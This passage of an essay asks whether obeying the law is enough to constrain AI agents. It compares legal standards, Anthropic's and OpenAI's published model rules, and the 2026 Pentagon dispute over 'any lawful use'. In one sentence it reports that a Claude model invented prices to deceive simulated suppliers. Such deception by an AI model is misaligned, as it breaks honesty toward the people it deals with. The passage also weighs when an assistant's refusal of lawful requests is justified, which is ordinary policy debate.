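A court can refuse to enforce a contract even if no one broke the law by offering it. In Hohfeld's scheme, unconscionability takes away the seller's power to bind the customer but usually leaves the liberty to make the offer. Some states, including Ohio, prohibit unconscionable sales practices. Elsewhere, a law-bound agent could send the washing-machine contract to 100,000 people, collect from everyone who pays, and drop its claim against anyone who gets a lawyer.

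Most of these standards also apply only to business dealings. Of the laws in the table, section 826 comes closest to covering the brother's letter to his grieving sister, because he means to hurt her and decent people would be appalled. But German courts generally award money for suffering only if the victim's health or another specially protected interest was injured, and grief alone doesn't qualify. The American tort of outrageous conduct, which also requires a moral judgment, would rarely cover the letter either.

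Courts also make these judgments after the fact. Williams bought her stereo in 1962, and the appeals court ruled in 1965. In three years, an AI agent could sell on the same terms to more people than the furniture store ever served.

### Are these standards too vague to follow?

People who have to obey these standards often complain that they can't tell what the words require. Sawchak (2012) writes that North Carolina's courts decide whether a business practice is unfair by applying a list of adjectives, and usually can't explain why the adjectives do or don't fit. Hart made a similar complaint about the crime of corrupting public morals. Vagueness is more serious there because a publisher who guesses wrong can go to prison, not just lose some revenue as a shop usually does when it misjudges what is unconscionable.

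Vagueness also has a use. When Congress banned unfair methods of competition in 1914, it declined to list them because any list would soon be out of date or full of loopholes. An exact rule shows a law-bound agent how close it can go to the legal limit, while an agent that doesn't know where the limit is has some reason to stay well short of it.

Language models may make vague standards easier to follow. As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, models can already read laws and judgments in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate "unconscionable" into computer code. The rulings also seem to follow a pattern that models could learn. *Demystifying Unconscionability* analysed 463 American cases from 2013 to 2017 and concluded that courts apply the doctrine very predictably. Part of that predictability may come from how often claims fail. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been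 right about 74% of the decided claims in Boliek's *Williams* group. A model would have to do better than that to be of much use to customers who deserve to win.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics partly because legal rules are usually clearer than moral ones. That advantage mostly disappears when a legal rule depends on a moral word such as "unconscionable". But a court can still settle a dispute about what "unconscionable" means, which is another advantage they mention, whereas nobody has the authority to settle what "cruel" means.

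Case law is a poor guide when judges are about to change their minds. A model that had read every precedent in the District of Columbia in 1962 would probably have told the furniture store that its clause was enforceable. Judges who had read the same precedents condemned the store but still ruled for it. For new kinds of conduct, such as a companion chatbot's sales pitch, there may be few precedents.

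A developer has to tell even a model that predicts well how much risk to take. The model might estimate a 30% chance that a court would strike down the washing-machine price. It would make the sale if told to avoid only what is probably unlawful, but refuse if told to avoid any risk above 10%. The stricter setting would also make it refuse some expensive loans that would have helped people. The right setting depends on how bad it is to overcharge the woman compared with leaving her to wash her clothes in the sink, and the developer can't learn that by reading more cases.

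## Whether legality is enough for an AI agent

A developer who has settled how much legal risk an agent may take still has to decide what the agent should do when there is no legal risk at all. One answer is that it should do whatever its principal wants. The case against that answer has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A law-bound agent does anything lawful that its principal wants.
2. Much serious wrongdoing is lawful.
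3. Some principals will want it done.
4. Conscience, shame and effort keep most people from most lawful wrongs, but they don't restrain the agent.
5. So an agent limited only by law will do serious wrongs that people would often not have done themselves, and legality alone is not enough.

The opening premise is true by definition. The law-bound agent is only a test case, but in 2026 the Pentagon demanded contract terms that came close to describing one.

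How much serious wrongdoing is lawful depends on what counts as serious. The worst things anyone could ask an agent to do, such as help with a massacre, are nearly all crimes. Most lawful wrongs are less serious, but not all. In most American states, a man can legally spend two years destroying his wife's confidence, and an assistant can legally watch someone take a fatal dose of methotrexate and say nothing. Legislators may close such gaps as AI makes them worse, and they have begun to do so for chatbots that pose as people. But Kolt and colleagues point to a "pacing problem," in which lawmakers often react to new technology too late to do much good.

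Some principals will give an agent instructions that lead it to do lawful harm. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments, some people asked for cheating to gain a few cents. Very few people would send the brother's letter, but if one in 10,000 of an assistant's 100 million users asked for something that bad once a year, the assistant would do such things 10,000 times a year. Companies don't have to be malicious, either. A lender that tells its agent to increase renewals may want only the revenue, and if its rivals exploit their customers lawfully, it loses money by holding back.

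The premise about restraint is the easiest to doubt, because the principal still has a conscience even if the agent doesn't, and the brother still has to ask for the letter. But delegation seems to weaken that check, because people in the same experiments were far less honest when they gave a machine a goal than when they reported the rolls themselves. The agent also saves its principal the work. Kolt and colleagues note that most laws presuppose human abilities and limits, and that lawmakers expected only partial enforcement. They are mainly worried about machines that obey too perfectly, but the point also applies to lawful conduct. For example, a county can safely publish every property deed as long as hardly anyone has the patience to read them all.

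On the other hand, an agent has no temper and bears no grudges. A man who writes to his sister himself at midnight may write something worse than he would have asked an agent to write in the morning. Nobody knows whether total cruelty would rise or fall if agents wrote most letters. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that some serious wrongs would become easier, which seems safe to assume.

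It also needs the unlisted assumption that developers can add some limit beyond the law without doing more harm than they prevent. Most of the real disagreement is about this assumption.

### What the defenders of law claim

O'Keefe and colleagues think aligning agents to law is more legitimate than aligning them to values a developer has picked. They conclude that where obedience to the principal isn't enough, researchers should work mainly on law. But they expressly deny that law should be the "sole constraint" beyond obedience, or that law alone will always be satisfactory.

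Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, meaning that it is "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe and ethical AI. They write that law encodes only a small part of a community's values. Developers could go further by, for example, having assistants look after their users' long-term health.

They also don't want agents to obey every law. They think a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and they suggest international human rights as a possible standard for such conflicts. This concedes more than it seems to, because someone other than the legislature that passed a statute has to decide when it is bad enough for an agent to disobey.

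So the defenders of law accept the argument's conclusion, but they might still dispute how many problems remain once agents follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues say in a footnote that legal constraints would solve most of the problems value-alignment is meant to solve, so developers and users could safely give agents a greater variety of values. This is plausible for hacking, fraud, weapons and coups, since nearly all of that is illegal, but not for how people treat their families, customers and friends.

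### Rules without a legislature

Legislators vote in public, voters can remove them, and courts can strike down the laws they pass. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the American constitution divides the legislature into bodies with different electorates, so a new law needs broad agreement. A company can write rules for its assistant without such agreement. The people who write these rules decide what everybody else can get help with, and the article describes them as a "very narrow slice of the global population", a phrase it borrows from the investor Marc Andreessen.

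Kolt and colleagues complain that these decisions are often opaque and involve little public input. They note that Anthropic's first constitution for Claude drew on Apple's terms of service as well as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A user who is refused help has no court to appeal to. Since the conduct is lawful, the company may be withholding help with something that elected representatives considered and chose to allow.

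Mill, who feared the pressure of neighbours, would have seen the danger. No neighbour has ever had a say in so many people's letters.

O'Keefe and colleagues' main example is Google's Gemini. In early 2024, its image generator drew racially diverse people when users asked for German soldiers of 1943, and refused to draw a white couple although it drew couples of other races. Google had been trying to make its pictures more varied. Many people concluded that the company's mostly liberal employees had put their politics into the product. Researchers have since repeatedly found that the political views chatbots express are closest to the centre-left. Critics on the left also complain of bias.

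The episode shows how a company's values can make an AI handle a harmless request badly, but it is a poor argument for requiring only that an AI obey the law. Google said it hadn't intended these results, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, if so, Gemini had also failed to do what its developer wanted. An agent bound only by law could have drawn the same soldiers, because historically absurd pictures are legal. Unlike the letter, a picture of a white couple wrongs nobody.

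The objection about legitimacy is a good reason for developers to keep their extra rules few and public, but not a reason to have none. Legislators who leave an act lawful have rarely decided that anyone must help with it. Developers also can't avoid taking sides by having no extra rules, because an agent that does anything lawful for its principal favours the brother over the sister, which no legislature voted for either.

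### When an assistant merely declines

The usual reasons for keeping the law out of private life are objections to investigating and punishing people. An AI agent that refuses to help someone does neither, so several of these objections don't apply to its refusal.

| Reason for leaving a wrong lawful | Does it count against an assistant that declines? |
|---|---|
| The wrong is hard to prove | Hardly. The assistant can go by what the user says, and a mistaken refusal usually costs a few minutes |
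| Investigating it would be intrusive | Only if the assistant questions users about their motives or searches their files |
| Officials would pick whom to punish | Yes. A model may refuse some groups more readily than others, though testers can check for this |
| A ban would discourage innocent conduct | Yes. People may stop confiding in the assistant, or avoid innocent requests that look bad |
| A ban would make the remaining wrongdoing worse | A little. Some users will move to a laxer model or hide their reasons |
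| Acting well is worth more if nobody compels it | No. The brother can still write the letter himself |
| People have a right to do wrong | No. A refusal doesn't interfere with them |

These answers apply only if the assistant does nothing beyond declining. If it reports the user to an employer or locks him out of his account, it is acting more like the police, and the reasons for restraint apply again.

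They also assume that the user has another way to do the thing. If every assistant refuses to search 10,000 people's records, hardly anyone will be able to do it, and the refusals will work much like a ban. That may be welcome if it stops a stalker, but it is more worrying if it stops a journalist.

### What two companies require

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document about how their models should behave, and both documents go well beyond what the law requires. This section compares Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 with the December 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

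| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's *Model Spec* |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Claude should almost never lie to anyone it deals with, even kindly | The assistant shouldn't mislead the user by what it says or leaves out, unless the user asks for something like role-play |
| Manipulation | Claude shouldn't exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning, or influence them in ways it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing | The assistant shouldn't steer users towards an agenda of its own, encourage isolation, or tailor political persuasion to exploit particular people's characteristics |
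| Third parties | Claude should weigh harm to them, and not harm or deceive them on a principal's behalf | The assistant should avoid serious harm to others, and not give out private information about people even if it is somewhere online |

In the piano sale, the constitution would stop an agent from bluffing about the buyer's maximum, because the seller is someone the agent deals with. It would probably let the agent keep quiet about the school, since it tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but not to represent their interests. The *Model Spec*'s honesty rule is written mostly in terms of the user, so it is less clear how far the rule protects the seller.

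The constitution is stricter about lying than many people would be. A companion built on Claude couldn't tell the woman with dementia that her husband was running late, and would have to find something true and gentle to say instead.

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules, ranked in what Kolt and colleagues describe as a "chain of command". Anthropic relies more on judgment, and tells Claude to ask what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its place. Part of Anthropic's stated reason, which is close to the premise about restraint, is that conscience and ordinary decency protect people where the letter of the law permits something terrible. Anthropic wants that protection to survive when AI does the work. Outsiders can predict and criticise explicit rules more easily, but judgment works better for cases like the brother's letter, which a list of forbidden topics is unlikely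 to mention.

A model can break the rules its developer publishes for it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, invented prices to deceive its simulated suppliers, which goes against Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic also says that some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.

### "Any lawful use"

Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered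 his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI service contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Its objection to autonomous weapons was largely that Claude wasn't reliable enough. A manufacturer can object to a use of its product on those grounds whether or not the law allows that use.

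Anthropic objected to surveillance because it considered the law out of date. Just Security's *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702* quotes a 26 February statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that where such surveillance is legal, this is "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. Government agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant or court order. They need "just a procurement contract", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance*. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told senators that the bureau buys commercially available information and regards this as constitutional, according to FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance*.

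AI changes how such records can be used. In a passage quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Amodei warned that it can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". An agent could compile such a picture of one person, such as the woman hiding at her sister's house, and a government could compile one for everyone.

The Pentagon's main reason was democratic. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objected to terms that limited the department "beyond what is in the law". He also said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and refuse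 its business, but that the department can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument has some merit, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will be available, and people can argue at length about what counts as mass surveillance.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). He and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. Tapping everyone's phone without a warrant is illegal, but buying everyone's location history may not be. An "any lawful use" clause rules out the wiretaps but lets the government's lawyers decide whether the purchases are legal.

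At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

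Hegseth had said that many other vendors never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. After public criticism, OpenAI said it had added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. So a company can accept the Pentagon's phrase and still ask for a limit that the law doesn't impose.

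On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used its models nor switch them off, so the veto Hegseth complained of was only a contractual promise. Lin noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

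A week later Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The department had relied on two statutes, and the case about the other one went to the federal appeals court in Washington. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

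These rulings concern how the government may treat a company that refuses its terms, not whether the company was right to refuse. On surveillance, Anthropic had the better argument. The law on buying data dates from a time when nobody could have read it all, so the fact that a purchase is legal is weak evidence that the resulting profile is acceptable. Hegseth also weakened his complaint about a veto by pointing out that he had other suppliers, and Lin agreed that the department could choose one of them.

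But if every supplier refused, a few executives would set the country's surveillance policy. Amodei seems to accept that this isn't their job. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Congress should catch up" with the technology. In 2024 the House passed a bill requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying such data, but the Senate never acted on it.

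### Ways to fill the gap

Developers could start from moral views that nearly everyone shares. People who disagree about immigration can still agree that it is vile to torment a grieving mother. A developer who kept to such points would avoid most disputes like the one over Gemini. But shared moral views can be badly wrong, as English opinion about homosexuality was in 1957, so developers should include only wrongs that hurt someone who hasn't consented. People also agree less as the cases get harder. Most would condemn the message about the choir, fewer the alibi, and hardly any a bluff between professional negotiators.

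Companies can at least ask the public what rules an AI should follow. Kolt and colleagues mention efforts to draw principles for AI from public deliberation, and in 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A panel like that represents more people than a company's own staff does, though it isn't a legislature.

Professional duties are more detailed. Lawyers, doctors and accountants follow written codes that are stricter than the general law, and their professions have revised those codes over decades in response to complaints. Some of the duties protect outsiders. American lawyers, for example, may not lie to third persons or bring frivolous claims. An assistant that does a lawyer's work could reasonably follow the same rules, but they would also allow it some conduct the profession tolerates, such as bluffing about what a client will accept. And most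 of what assistants do, such as helping someone write to their sister, belongs to no profession and has no written code.

A fiduciary duty would help users most. Kolt and colleagues describe proposals for AI systems that act strictly in their users' best interests "while avoiding wrongdoing". Such a system wouldn't have praised the board-game café or belittled a lonely woman's new friends. But loyalty could make things worse for the sister, because a more loyal agent works harder for her brother. The condition about wrongdoing would protect her only if it covers more than breaking the law, and the developer would then have to say what else it covers.

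The remaining possibility is to let users choose their assistant's values, which would give them the variety that O'Keefe and colleagues hope for. This works well for protections that exist for the user's sake. A novelist who wants brutal criticism should be able to get it, and a man tired of hearing about his drinking can reasonably tell the assistant to drop the subject. But users can't give up protections that belong to someone else. If the brother may choose any values he likes, he will choose an assistant that writes the letter, and his sister will have no say.

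Users could set the limits that protect only themselves, and the companies that run assistants would owe those users loyalty. A short public list of minimums, which no user could switch off, would protect everyone else. Professional codes would supply the details where an assistant does a professional's job. Legislators could overrule the list by prohibiting more conduct or, as far as the First Amendment allows, by requiring companies to help with more. An assistant under these limits could still help the brother write to his sister, even angrily, but it wouldn't tell her that she had herself to blame.
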